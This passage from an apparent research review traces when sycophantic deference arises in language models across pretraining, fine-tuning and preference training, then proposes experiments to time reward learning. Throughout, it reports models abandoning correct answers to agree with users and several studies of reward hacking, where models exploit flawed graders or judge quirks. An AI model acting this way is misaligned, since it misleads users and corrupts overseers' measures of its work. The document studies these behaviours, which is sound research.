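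Huang and Cai measure deference by changing the user's stated view while keeping the planted verdict fixed. Their scale runs up to 0.5, which means that the second verdict always matches the user's view. They use "capitulation" for the extra abandonment of the planted verdict under pressure. For an opposing opinion, it is

$$S_{\text{op}} = \text{flip}(\text{opposing opinion}) - \text{flip}(\text{neutral remark}),$$

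where "flip" is the average probability that the second verdict differs from the planted one.

The neutral remark is necessary because models also change their verdicts without pressure. OLMo-3 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, did so at a rate of 0.46 at the end of its first pretraining stage. A model that knew little and guessed would have a rate near one half. So would a model with perfect moral judgement that ignored the planted verdict, because the researchers plant both verdicts for every story and one is always the opposite of the model's own view. The rate is therefore little evidence of what the model knows, but it does show that the planted verdict had almost no influence on the model, so it is odd to say the model gave that verdict up.

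### Yielding before post-training

OLMo-3 7B began to yield much more to users when its developers added data containing instructions and responses late in pretraining. Within 2,000 steps, $S_{\text{op}}$ rose from 0.24 to 0.59. Opposing opinions overturned about 70% of planted verdicts before the rise and 91% after it, while flips after the neutral remark fell from 46% to about 32%. So about 21 points of the 35-point rise came from yielding more to the user, and the other 14 came from keeping the verdict more often after the neutral remark.

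Over the same steps, the deference score stayed at 0.33–0.34 when the user stated an opinion in the same message as the question and there was no earlier verdict. OLMo-3 was already following users' opinions before the instruction data were added. The new data seem to have changed how it handled an opinion that came after an answer.

The timing differed in other lineages. K2-Horizon 3.7B yielded from the first checkpoint that Huang and Cai measured, with no lasting trend across 53 checkpoints, so it must have acquired the behaviour earlier. Apertus 8B, a multilingual Swiss model, stayed between 0.08 and 0.26 during pretraining, then rose from 0.10 to 0.27 at SFT. Its pretraining data also included instruction-style text, so such text doesn't always produce a large rise. Developers usually change several things at once between stages, so timing alone doesn't show the cause.

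Post-training raised average capitulation in some models and lowered it in others. OLMo-3 7B Instruct capitulated less than its base model, while OLMo-3 7B Think, which was trained from the same base to reason at length, capitulated more. Across 29 lineages, the median absolute change in $S_{\text{op}}$ from the base model to the released one was 0.11. If approval during post-training were the main source of deference, we would expect a more consistent increase.

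### The questions on which a model yields

Two models can yield to pressure equally often but on different questions. For each story, Huang and Cai measured how much the odds of a changed verdict shifted under pressure. They tested how well an earlier checkpoint's pattern predicted the released model's pattern, after accounting for the verdicts that the checkpoint changed without pressure. A score of 0 means the earlier pattern adds nothing to the prediction, and 1 means it predicts the final pattern perfectly.

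In the three lineages above, pretraining checkpoints scored at most 0.15, even when they yielded a lot. On OLMo-3's Think route, the SFT checkpoint scored 0.89 and the preference-trained checkpoint scored 0.91. On the Instruct route, the SFT checkpoint scored 0.53 and the preference-trained checkpoint scored 0.92.

Part of the reason is that most base models had no stable pattern for later training to preserve. Even the patterns of neighbouring pretraining checkpoints usually had little in common beyond the verdicts that changed without pressure. K2-Horizon's pattern persisted during pretraining but predicted little of the released model's pattern, so later training must have replaced much of it. Different post-training can also produce different patterns from the same base. Hermes-3 and Meta's own Instruct model both came from Llama-3.1 8B, but in the peanut story the opposing opinion raised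 the chance of a flip from 12% to 94% for Hermes-3 and only from 49% to 60% for Meta's model.

The exceptions are five OLMo-3 models that went from the base model to reward training without SFT. The base model's pattern predicted theirs with scores of 0.33 to 0.94, with the highest scores for the models trained on maths and code. This fits the second explanation, since reward training works on outputs that the model already produces, while SFT supplies new ones. But the scores fell to between 0.05 and 0.76 when the researchers used the models' chat template instead of plain speaker labels, which makes the evidence less clear.

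### How much preference training adds

In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) compared the main training stages of three open model families on three benchmarks. SycEval measures how often a model gives up a correct answer to a maths or medical question when the user argues against it. Perez and colleagues' opinion test measures agreement with a user's stated views, and 50% is neutral. ELEPHANT measures whether a model giving personal advice validates the user, avoids direct guidance or accepts a doubtful premise. Higher scores mean more sycophancy.

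| Benchmark | Model | Base | SFT | Preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| | OLMo-3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| | Tülu-3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| | OLMo-3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| | Tülu-3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
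| | OLMo-3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| | Tülu-3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

In all nine comparisons, the SFT checkpoint scored at least 92% as high as the preference-trained model. Preference training raised the score in four of them, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

The 92% figure understates the contribution of the later stages because it includes the base model's score. On the opinion test, Tülu-3 gained 19.9 points between the base model and the preference-trained one, 7.2 of them from preference training. OLMo-3 gained 21.9 points, with 8.0 from SFT, 2.2 from preference training and 11.7 from the last stage, which Yang and colleagues describe as reward training on verifiable answers. These results are evidence against preference training as the main source of sycophancy, but some of the increase did come after SFT.

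Approval may also have influenced the models indirectly. Yang and colleagues note that stronger models wrote much of the SFT data, and those models had already been through preference training. A small model that imitates their responses could learn to flatter without receiving any reward for approval. An open model's SFT checkpoint therefore can't show what SFT would produce from examples written only by people.

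Yang and colleagues also looked for the source of the sycophancy in the training data. They found a direction in each network's internal activity that separated sycophantic answers from others, then measured how strongly training examples activated it. On average, SFT and preference data activated it about equally, but the models saw 7 to 43 times as many SFT examples. In all three model families, the preferred responses in the preference data still activated it more strongly than the rejected ones, so those comparisons favoured sycophancy to some degree.

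### A change of answer depends on how firmly the model held it

On SycEval, all three base models gave up correct answers more often than their SFT versions. The base models may have given the user's view more weight, or their own answers may just have been less stable. Yao and colleagues distinguished between these explanations using multiple-choice questions on 13 checkpoints from five lineages.

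Let $p_0$ be the model's probabilities before anyone makes a suggestion, $a$ its preferred answer and $x$ the option that the user will suggest. The model's lead is

$$\text{gap}_0 = \log p_0(a) - \log p_0(x).$$

The push is how much the suggestion reduces this lead. The model can switch to $x$ only if the push is at least $\text{gap}_0$.

Suppose a base model's first-choice answer has a lead of 1 over its second choice, and a suggestion pushes the model toward the second choice by 2, so it switches. After post-training, the lead is 5 and the same suggestion pushes by 3. The model now keeps its answer, although the suggestion influenced it more than before. Someone counting only changed answers would wrongly conclude that the model had become less deferential. This mistake is a realistic risk in these lineages because post-training multiplied the typical lead by between two and twenty, without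 making the models correspondingly more accurate.

Yao and colleagues measured the push directly and found that base models already responded to who was speaking. A claim from a professor moved them more than one from a stranger who was usually wrong. The researchers made ten such comparisons between suggestions on four datasets. In 196 of 200 cases, the same suggestion had the stronger effect on both the base model and its released descendant.

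But much of this influence came from merely mentioning an option. The sentence "One of the listed options is B" makes no claim about the answer, but it had between half and all of the effect of the professor's claim. In base models, the stranger's claim had about the same effect as a mention. Some of what looks like deference in a base model is probably a tendency to repeat a recent letter.

Post-trained models drop an answer after a bare objection, while base models rarely do. This gap remained when Yao and colleagues compared models at equal firmness, so differences in firmness don't explain it. Tülu-3 dropped answers most often at its SFT checkpoint, and preference training then reduced the rate. In OLMo-2, an earlier model from the same developer as OLMo-3, the rate increased at every stage.

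Base models resist a bare objection but yielded often in Huang and Cai's tests, where the main measure used an opinion that favoured the other verdict. OLMo-3's response to a bare challenge rose from −0.03 to 0.17, which was later and much smaller than the rise in its response to such an opinion. Yao and colleagues also found that naming an alternative was more effective than expressing doubt alone. In conversation, the Llama-3.1 base model switched to the user's suggestion on about half of the questions it had answered correctly, regardless of how confident it was in its answer.

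### Following cues and playing a sycophant during pretraining

Studies of pretraining place the start of deference even earlier. According to Huang and Cai, the anonymous study *Learning to be fooled* (2026) followed OLMo-2 through pretraining and found that the model began to follow a suggested answer within a few billion tokens of a run that lasts for trillions. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) reports similar timing for a different cue. Researchers asked OLMo about its own mental states in five different ways. Before training, the wording changed how often it denied having them by only 0.4 percentage points, but from the first billion tokens onwards the difference was always more than 31 points. Like deferring to a user's opinion, answering the way a prompt seems to invite depends on cues in the prompt, but the two behaviours aren't the same.

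Two 2026 papers disagree about how much base models follow cues. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, July) concluded that base models generally give in to cues much less than post-trained models, and that post-training largely creates the weakness. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, October) identified a problem with the usual comparison. Many base models can barely answer questions in a chat format, so they have few correct answers to give up. In plain text, most of them followed cues often. When the base and post-trained versions were both tested in plain text, post-training made four of the six models less likely to give in.

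The October study traced cue-following to a few attention heads, which are parts of a network that carry information from one position in the text to another. In three models, resetting eight of these heads to the output they give without the cue reversed 69–92% of the answers the cue had changed, while resetting eight random heads reversed at most 8%. Copying the base model's settings for the relevant heads into a post-trained model hardly changed its behaviour, which suggests that post-training had not built cue-following into those heads.

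Very little SFT was then enough to bring out the behaviour in a chat format. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama-3.1 8B base model on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none of which contained a cue. The resulting model gave in about as often as, or more often than, a model trained on 939,000 examples. Even 200 examples of code had nearly the same effect. This is evidence against the idea that SFT teaches deference mainly through sycophantic examples, at least on multiple-choice questions. Flattery in personal advice might still depend on such examples.

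A network may also be able to represent sycophancy long before it often behaves that way. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) had checkpoints of OLMo-3 7B continue stories about a sycophantic character and about its opposite. They took the difference in internal activity between the two as a sycophancy direction. Adding this direction to the network's activity during generation made the text more sycophantic. They found such directions within the first 0.22% of pretraining, and early ones still worked on the fully trained model. Earlier checkpoints wrote too poorly for the method to work, so the directions may have formed sooner.

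But a model that can play a sycophant doesn't necessarily defer to users by default. It could learn to write villains, comedians and flatterers from novels without behaving like any of them in ordinary conversation. Adding the sycophancy direction to OLMo-3 also had less effect after preference training than after SFT, so preference training seems to have suppressed sycophancy.

### Deference before preference training isn't deference before competence

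Deference found in a base model must have come before preference training, but by then the model had also learned a great deal about language, facts and reasoning.

*Learning to be fooled* comes closest to tracking skill and deference on the same checkpoints in early pretraining. According to its subtitle, pretraining "grows knowledge but keeps the scar of framing susceptibility". A model a few billion tokens into training knows very little, so following a suggested answer almost certainly comes before most factual knowledge. But at that point the model has no good answer to give instead, and relying on a suggestion is a sensible way to predict text if most suggestions in the training data are right.

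Gupta and colleagues found that the same process helps models use correct suggestions. Reducing Gemma-2-2b's attention to the sentence "I think the answer is X" removed 75% of the wrong answers the sentence had caused and 76% of the accuracy it had added when X was right. Early cue-following is therefore better described as using information from the prompt than as seeking approval, although it can later serve that purpose.

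Post-training gives the opposite order for at least one behaviour, with deference appearing after knowledge. Yao and colleagues measured accuracy and deference at the same checkpoints. On three of their four datasets, post-training changed accuracy by only a few percentage points but made models much more likely to abandon a correct answer after a bare objection. However, they tested only a few checkpoints per lineage, and knowing the answer to a multiple-choice question is only one kind of competence.

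Huang and Cai tested whether each checkpoint could tell clearly wrong actions from acceptable ones on a separate set of 102 stories. They used this test as a pass/fail check and did not plot skill against yielding. Apertus passed it at pretraining checkpoints where it yielded little, so in that lineage basic understanding came before strong yielding. They also tracked each model's own verdicts, but compared them with the released model's rather than with the right answers.

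Greater ability can reduce deference, but the evidence comes from comparing different models or ways of answering. Huang and Cai found that the user's opinion influenced the second verdict more than the model's own judgement did at all 60 OLMo-3 7B checkpoints where they compared the two. The model's own judgement had more influence in both released 32B models. Gupta and colleagues found that letting Tülu-3 8B reason before answering cut its rate of giving in from 84% to 10% on arithmetic, which it could rework itself, but only from 92% to 64% on knowledge questions.

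None of these studies closely tracks both deference and a difficult skill, such as writing correct programs, through a single reward training run. They show that deference can start before preference training, but they don't establish that reward training increases deference before it improves such a skill.

### Early deference changes the starting point for reward training

Early deference does strengthen one part of the easy-reward argument, because the model is already more likely to defer when the reward arrives. Suppose SFT raises the chance that a model gives in to a user from 10% to 40%, and the evaluator then rewards giving in. In the earlier illustration with separate parameters, the time to reach 50% falls from about 13.3 units to 1.6. A skill that starts at 1% would take 108 units.

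A high starting probability also leaves less to learn. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* showed that the shift from preference training depends on $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is how often the model already shows the behaviour. This is 0.25 for a behaviour that appears half the time, but only about 0.075 at 92%, which was SmolLM3's score on the opinion test after SFT. That score didn't change in preference training, but this doesn't prove that the preference data were neutral, because a mild preference for agreement would have had little effect on a score that was already so high.

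The SycEval results are more informative because all three SFT checkpoints scored between 50% and 61%, which left room to rise or fall. Preference training lowered the score in two of the three families. For those two, the preference data probably didn't favour giving up correct answers, or it did but something else in the training outweighed it. A high starting probability makes deference quick to reinforce only when the reward favours deference.

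Deference can also rise when training rewards something other than approval. Gupta and colleagues compared preference-trained checkpoints of Tülu-3 and OLMo-2 with the final versions, which had been trained further with rewards for answers that a program could check. Misleading cues had more influence on the final versions in 12 of 13 tests. When the cue was a suggested answer, swapping the attention patterns of six middle layers between the two checkpoints of Tülu-3 8B or OLMo-2 7B moved each checkpoint 61–73% of the way to the other's level of influence. The last stage had apparently changed how the models used a mechanism they already had. An early rise in deference during reward training would therefore not by itself show that the model had learned approval as the easy part of its reward.

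## How the order could be measured

To tell which of two reward components a model learned first, researchers need a rule for deciding when it learned each one. A small laboratory could do this with existing methods. The full procedure below is a proposal, though several studies have used parts of it, mostly to find when a model learned a word, a skill or a way of cheating.

### The half-gain step

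The half-gain step of a reward component is the training step at which the component has made half of its total improvement. If $s_0$ is its score before training and $s_T$ its score at the end, this is the first step at which the score reaches

$$s_0 + \tfrac{1}{2}(s_T - s_0).$$

In an invented example, approval rises from 0.40 to 0.90 during a run, and accuracy rises from 0.20 to 0.50. One way to measure the order is to compare the steps at which each completes half its rise. Approval reaches its halfway point of 0.65 at step 120, and accuracy reaches its halfway point of 0.35 at step 600, so approval comes first by 480 steps. A different rule could give a very different gap.

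| Rule | Approval | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the component's own gain | step 120 | step 600 |
| Fixed threshold of 0.6 | shortly before step 120 | never |
| Fixed threshold of 0.3 | before training | before step 600 |

With a threshold of 0.6, the model seems never to have learned the task, although its accuracy more than doubled. With a threshold of 0.3, it seems to have learned approval before the run began, although it gained more than half of its approval score during the run.

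The half-gain step adapts a measure that Chang and Bergen borrowed from research on children in *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021). They recorded how well four language models predicted each of 611 common words at about 200 points in training, and fitted an S-shaped curve to each word's results. A word's "age of acquisition" was the step at which its curve passed halfway between chance and the model's best performance on that word. The half-gain step uses the starting score as a baseline instead of chance, because reward training starts from a model that already has skills.

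A serious weakness of the halfway mark is that even a tiny gain has one. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, tracked 91 simple tasks during the pretraining of nine models. When they ordered the tasks by the first checkpoint with 50% accuracy, the average rank correlation between models was 0.86. It fell to 0.53 when they used half of each model's own best score instead. They suggest that a weak model can reach half of a poor best score early without being any good at the task. Some of the closer agreement with the 50% threshold may arise because all the tasks a model never learned tied for last place in its ranking. Still, the half-gain step is safer for comparing components within a run than for comparing models. A laboratory should report it alongside the starting and final scores and the step at which the component reached at least one fixed threshold.

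The step at which a curve reaches its halfway mark also depends on when training stops. If the invented run had ended at step 600, accuracy would have gained only 0.15, and its halfway mark would have been 0.275, which it passed earlier than the halfway mark for the full run. The run should therefore continue until both curves level off.

Some curves never level off. Ficarra, Cotterell and Warstadt (2025), in *A Distributional Perspective on Word Learning in Neural Language Models*, found that halfway thresholds work only for scores that move in roughly one direction. They instead counted a word as learned from the point when its score settled close to its neighbouring values. In reward training, a component's score can rise and then collapse, in which case a laboratory could measure the gain up to the peak and report the later loss separately. *Babysit A Language Model From Scratch* (2024)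 reports that word-learning curves often pause partway, so a single S-shaped curve fits them badly. Reading the date from a lightly smoothed curve avoids assuming a shape.

### Components that are never learned, and repeated runs

A component that gains almost nothing has no useful half-gain step. A laboratory could set a minimum gain in advance, such as ten percentage points. If a run ends at step 1,000 and the component has gained less than that, the laboratory could record it as "not learned by step 1,000". It should keep such runs in the analysis, because dropping them would make the component look easier to learn than it is.

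In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) measured when reward hacking began, that is, when a model started exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. They trained small Qwen models on programming problems in 325 runs and defined the onset as the first step at which at least half of the outputs hacked. If a run never reached that level, they recorded its last step as the onset. This keeps the run in the data, but its last step then counts toward the average as if hacking had begun there. A median avoids this problem as long as more than half of the runs have a real onset.

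The laboratory would put a range on the gap by repeating the run with different random seeds and subtracting the two half-gain steps within each run. For example, four runs might give gaps of 380, 450, 480 and 570 steps. In a fifth, approval might be halfway at step 150 and accuracy still not learned by step 1,000, so the gap is more than 850. The median is 480, however far above 850 the fifth gap is. With five independent runs, the range from the smallest gap to the largest has about a 94% chance of containing the true median, however the gaps are distributed. Here that range runs from 380 to somewhere above 850.

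Five runs give only a rough estimate of when a component is learned. When Deng and colleagues used the median onset of five real runs to predict that of five others with the same settings, they were off by about 24% on average, partly because of noise in the runs they were predicting. For a component with a half-gain step of 600, that error would be about 140 steps, so five runs would be enough to confirm a gap of 480 steps, but probably not one of 50.

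The average of several runs can also be unlike any single run. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) reset the last layers of a small Qwen model in 80 different random ways and retrained each version on text that included some multiple-choice questions. With one mixture, the versions split into two groups. One scored close to zero because it didn't answer in the required format, and the other scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. The versions also formed separate groups on a continuous measure of error, so the scoring rule alone didn't cause the split. When runs split like this, the laboratory should separately report how many runs learned the component and when those runs learned it.

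### Traps in the curves

**Nested criteria.** If an output can satisfy the hard component only by also satisfying the easy one, the easy one can't come second, as with the nested formats of Sanyal and colleagues. Ordinary rewards often have this structure. For example, *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models* (2026) lists a maths reward with 0.1 points for a non-empty answer block, 0.5 for a numeric answer and 2 for the right one. Suppose half of a model's numeric answers are right throughout training, and the share of outputs with a numeric answer rises from 30% to 100%. Measured accuracy then rises from 15% to 50% and reaches half its gain at the same step as the format does, though the model's arithmetic hasn't improved. The remedy is to grade saved outputs again with a lenient program that finds the answer wherever it is, and to report accuracy among the outputs that satisfy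 the easy component.

*Unlocking Zero-Shot Geospatial Reasoning via Indirect Rewards* (2025) plots each reward component of a GRPO run separately. The format score quickly came close to its maximum, while the accuracy score kept rising until it levelled off near the end. But the accuracy score penalised unreadable answers as well as wrong ones, so part of its early rise may have come from better formatting.

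**Components that start near their maximum.** A format score that rises from 0.92 to 0.98 has a half-gain step, even though the model had little left to learn. The minimum-gain rule excludes it, and the laboratory could then choose a less familiar format. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, track each component's average score as a fraction of its possible range, which is convenient to log. They warn that the model may not be able to reach the rest of that range. Tian, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RARE*, call a criterion saturated when every output sampled for a prompt gets full credit. This test can be looser than it sounds, because a criterion that the model satisfies 90% of the time would count as saturated in 43% of groups of eight outputs.

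Noise in test scores causes larger timing errors for components that are learned slowly. Testing on 100 questions gives a standard error of about 0.048 at a score of either 0.35 or 0.65. In the invented run, approval climbs quickly, so an error of that size shifts the point where it reaches its halfway mark by only about 23 steps. Accuracy climbs slowly, so the same error shifts its halfway point by about 190 steps. Noise also makes a slow curve more likely to touch its halfway mark too soon. The laboratory could test the slow component on 1,600 questions, which would cut the timing error to about 48 steps. It could also require the score to stay above the mark for three checkpoints in a row, a rule that Liu, Sun and colleagues also tried.

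Smoothing can create an apparent gap between reward components that are recorded at different intervals. The component curves in *CorrGRPO* (2026) are moving averages with a decay factor of 0.6, which would normally delay a steadily rising curve by about one and a half recorded points. If a laboratory recorded format at every step and accuracy at every twentieth step, this smoothing would delay the format curve by about 1.5 steps and the accuracy curve by about 30. Both components should be measured at the same checkpoints and on the same held-out prompts.

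All-or-nothing scoring can exaggerate the gap between learning format and learning accuracy. Suppose a problem takes ten reasoning steps, and the chance of getting each one right rises steadily from 50% to 95% over 900 training steps. That chance is halfway through its rise at training step 450. If the reasoning steps are independent, the chance of a fully correct solution rises from 0.1% to 60%, and it isn't halfway until about training step 773. On a chart, the model would seem to learn very little for hundreds of training steps and then improve suddenly. A format check doesn't require a series of correct reasoning steps, so its score doesn't have this delay.

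*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends replacing exact-match scores with continuous ones where possible and splitting the results by difficulty. For maths, a laboratory could log the share of correct steps or the probability the model assigns to the right answer. Splitting the results can reveal changes that an average hides. Biderman and colleagues cite work in which a smooth overall loss concealed abrupt progress on particular kinds of example. Some jumps will remain even with continuous scores. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that performance on a multiple-choice exam still turned upwards at a certain point even when measured by the probability of the right answer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, concludes that the choice of metric explains some sudden gains but not all. The laboratory should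 also log the all-or-nothing score, because that is what the training rewards.

If a language model grades both approval and quality, a more confident tone may raise both scores. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes training Qwen3-4B on a judge's score plus a bonus for a known quirk, such as self-praise, with the two parts logged separately. After training with the self-praise bonus on instruction-following tasks, the model scored 23.7% on a strict test of following instructions, compared with 33.3% after training without a bonus. But it scored 10.5 against 8.5 on Arena-Hard, a benchmark where a language model compares answers, so someone relying on that benchmark would have concluded that the bonus had helped.

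The best remedy is an exact check on correctness. Where none exists, the laboratory could rewrite a sample of answers to sound more confident without changing their content, and measure how much the judge's scores change. The separate log that Wang, Hao and colleagues kept is only a partial safeguard, because the same underlying model produced both the quality score and the bonus.

### Each component alone, then both together

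The simplest of three proposed experiments would distinguish slow learning from interference. A laboratory would train the same model on the box alone, on correct answers alone, and on both. A lenient checker would grade correctness, so that the model could earn the point without the box. Because the runs might end at different accuracies, the laboratory should compare them at the same accuracy, such as 0.35.

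Suppose that format reaches its halfway point at step 40 in every run that rewards it, and that accuracy reaches 0.35 at step 500 when trained alone and at step 600 when trained with format. In the combined run, accuracy is 560 steps behind format. Of those, 460 would come from accuracy being slower to learn even when trained alone, and 100 from adding the format reward. If accuracy reached 0.35 sooner in the combined run than when trained alone, the format reward would have helped.

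The extra 100 steps might arise because learning the format disturbs the weights that the arithmetic depends on, or because the format points dilute the signal for correctness. A fourth set of runs could distinguish these causes by replacing the box component with one that awards points at random, as often as the model earned the box point in the combined run. Random points teach the model nothing, so a similar delay would suggest dilution.

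If accuracy is still learned much later when it is trained alone, simplicity and starting probability could both still explain the gap. If most of the gap disappears when the components are trained separately, or if the dummy causes most of it, the way rewards combine is the better explanation.

A small laboratory could make this measurement. Deng and colleagues used about 9,000 GPU hours for a little over 75,000 training steps, or about 0.12 GPU hours per step. At that rate, four kinds of run, each repeated with five seeds for 1,000 steps, would take about 2,400 GPU hours.

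### Simple and complex rules at matched starting rates

To separate the effect of simplicity from that of starting probability, the experiment needs rules that differ in one but not the other. A simple rule might be to start every answer with the same code word. A complex rule might be to end it with one of ten code words, chosen by the last digit of the sum of the numbers in the problem. An output can satisfy both rules. The laboratory would use SFT to prepare versions of the model that follow each rule either 1% or 30% of the time, then reward the two rules equally. In half of the runs, the simple rule would apply to the end of the answer and the complex rule to the start.

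| Result | Explanation it supports |
|---|---|
| The simple rule rises first even when it starts at 1% and the complex rule at 30% | Simplicity |
| Whichever rule starts at 30% rises first, and rules with equal starting rates rise together | Starting probability |
| The simple rule rises first at equal rates, but a head start reverses the order | Both |
| The order changes when only the scale of the rewards or the update rule changes | How the rewards combine |

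The most informative test compares a simple rule that starts at 1% with a complex one that starts at 30%. In the earlier illustration with separate parameters, a rule starting at 1% took about 30 times as long to learn as one starting at 30% under the plain gradient, and about 11 times as long under GDPO. If the ratios in a real run were similar and didn't depend on which rule was simple, they would strongly support starting probability as the explanation for the order.

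*Countdown-Code* (2026) is the closest existing test. Its reward had a loophole, and the researchers logged the true result separately without using it in training. Only two of eight unmodified models learned to exploit the loophole. After supervised fine-tuning on about 15,600 examples, 1.2% of which showed the exploit, all the models still almost never used it at the start of reward training, but every one learned to use it within 100 steps. The three small models learned it sooner when a larger share of the examples showed it. This supports the idea that starting probability affects how soon a model learns an exploit, but the loophole was the same throughout, so the experiment doesn't compare that effect with the effect of simplicity.

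Other results suggest that the starting rate alone won't determine the order. Deng and colleagues found that a model with a higher rate of hacking before training sometimes took longer to reach the onset, and that the order of the prompts, the learning rate and the number of outputs per prompt all changed when the onset came. In the experiments by Wang, Hao and colleagues, the model began to exploit the judge's quirk between steps 68 and 478 in six of eight settings and never did in the other two. It tended to start sooner when, in the first 60 steps, outputs with the quirk were also more likely to be good answers. That pattern rests on only six runs, but it is a reason to choose code words unrelated to whether an answer is right.

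The same researchers measured difficulty separately by asking the untrained model to produce each quirk. It used specific words every time, praised itself 95% of the time and followed a rigid format 66% of the time. The model learned to exploit the format in only one run, and it learned more gradually there than in the other runs. A laboratory could use the same test to check that its complex rule is harder for the model.

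Besides raising a rule's starting rate, SFT may teach the model to work out the right closing word. Reward training would then only have to make the model apply the rule more often, which is a simple change. In that case, a result in favour of starting probability would be weak evidence about rules that a model can't yet work out.

### Approval against correctness

The last experiment would reward approval and correctness together, then test the model on questions where they conflict. The training questions would be multiple-choice, with four options and a known answer. In each one, the user would favour an option picked at random, so the user's opinion would carry no information about the right answer. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point and the judge gives 0.8 for agreeing with the user. When the user is wrong, a model that can find the right answer earns more by giving it. If such a model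 still began to agree with wrong users more often early in training, then did so less often later, that would be unusually clear evidence that it learned to win approval first, because the reward never favoured agreement on those questions.

To look for this, the laboratory would set aside questions that the model answered correctly and firmly before training, for example by giving the right option at least 20 times the probability of the one the user would later suggest. At every checkpoint, it would measure the right option's lead without the suggestion and how much the suggestion reduced that lead. It would need both measurements because a change in firmness alone can alter how many answers flip. Yao and colleagues compared suggestions within five groups of questions, ranked by firmness separately for each checkpoint. Fixed levels of firmness would be safer for comparing checkpoints, since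 the firmest fifth early in training may be less firm than the firmest fifth later. Reading the answer from the probabilities of the option letters seems reliable, because in nearly all of Yao and colleagues' tests it matched the letter the model went on to write at least 98.5% of the time.

Measuring competence requires separate questions that the model mostly gets wrong at first and that include no opinion from the user. Persuasive presentation also needs its own curve, such as the share of wrong answers that the judge approves when the user has expressed no view.

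The explanations again make different predictions. If simplicity determines the order, deference should rise early on every subject, even in a model that rarely defers before reward training, because agreeing is the same rule everywhere. If starting probability determines the order, deference should rise early only in models that already defer fairly often, and SFT that makes deference rare should delay the rise. If the combination of rewards determines the order, changing the weight on approval, or rewarding approval only when the answer is right, should change the order even when the starting model stays the same.

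Several results would count against approval coming first:

- Accuracy on the hard questions reaches its half-gain step before either deference or persuasion in most runs.
- Deference rises only on questions where the model was unsure, which may be a reasonable response to not knowing.
- Deference is high before the run and doesn't rise further. Huang and Cai found it before post-training in most model families, so the laboratory has to measure it at step zero.
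- Deference rises just as much in a comparison run that rewards only correct answers. The approval reward then didn't cause the rise, even if it came first.

*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) describes a run that resembles the first of these results. The researchers trained a model on a flawed check and also scored its solutions with a stricter check that didn't affect the reward. Early on, solutions that passed both checks outnumbered those that passed only the flawed one. The share that passed the stricter check peaked at 49% near step 100 and then fell to 12%, while the share that passed the flawed check climbed to 86%. The model's reasoning about how to exploit the flaw didn't cross the researchers' threshold of 0.25 until about step 103. In this run, the model succeeded at the real task before exploitation replaced that success, though passing a flawed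 check isn't the same as winning a person's approval.
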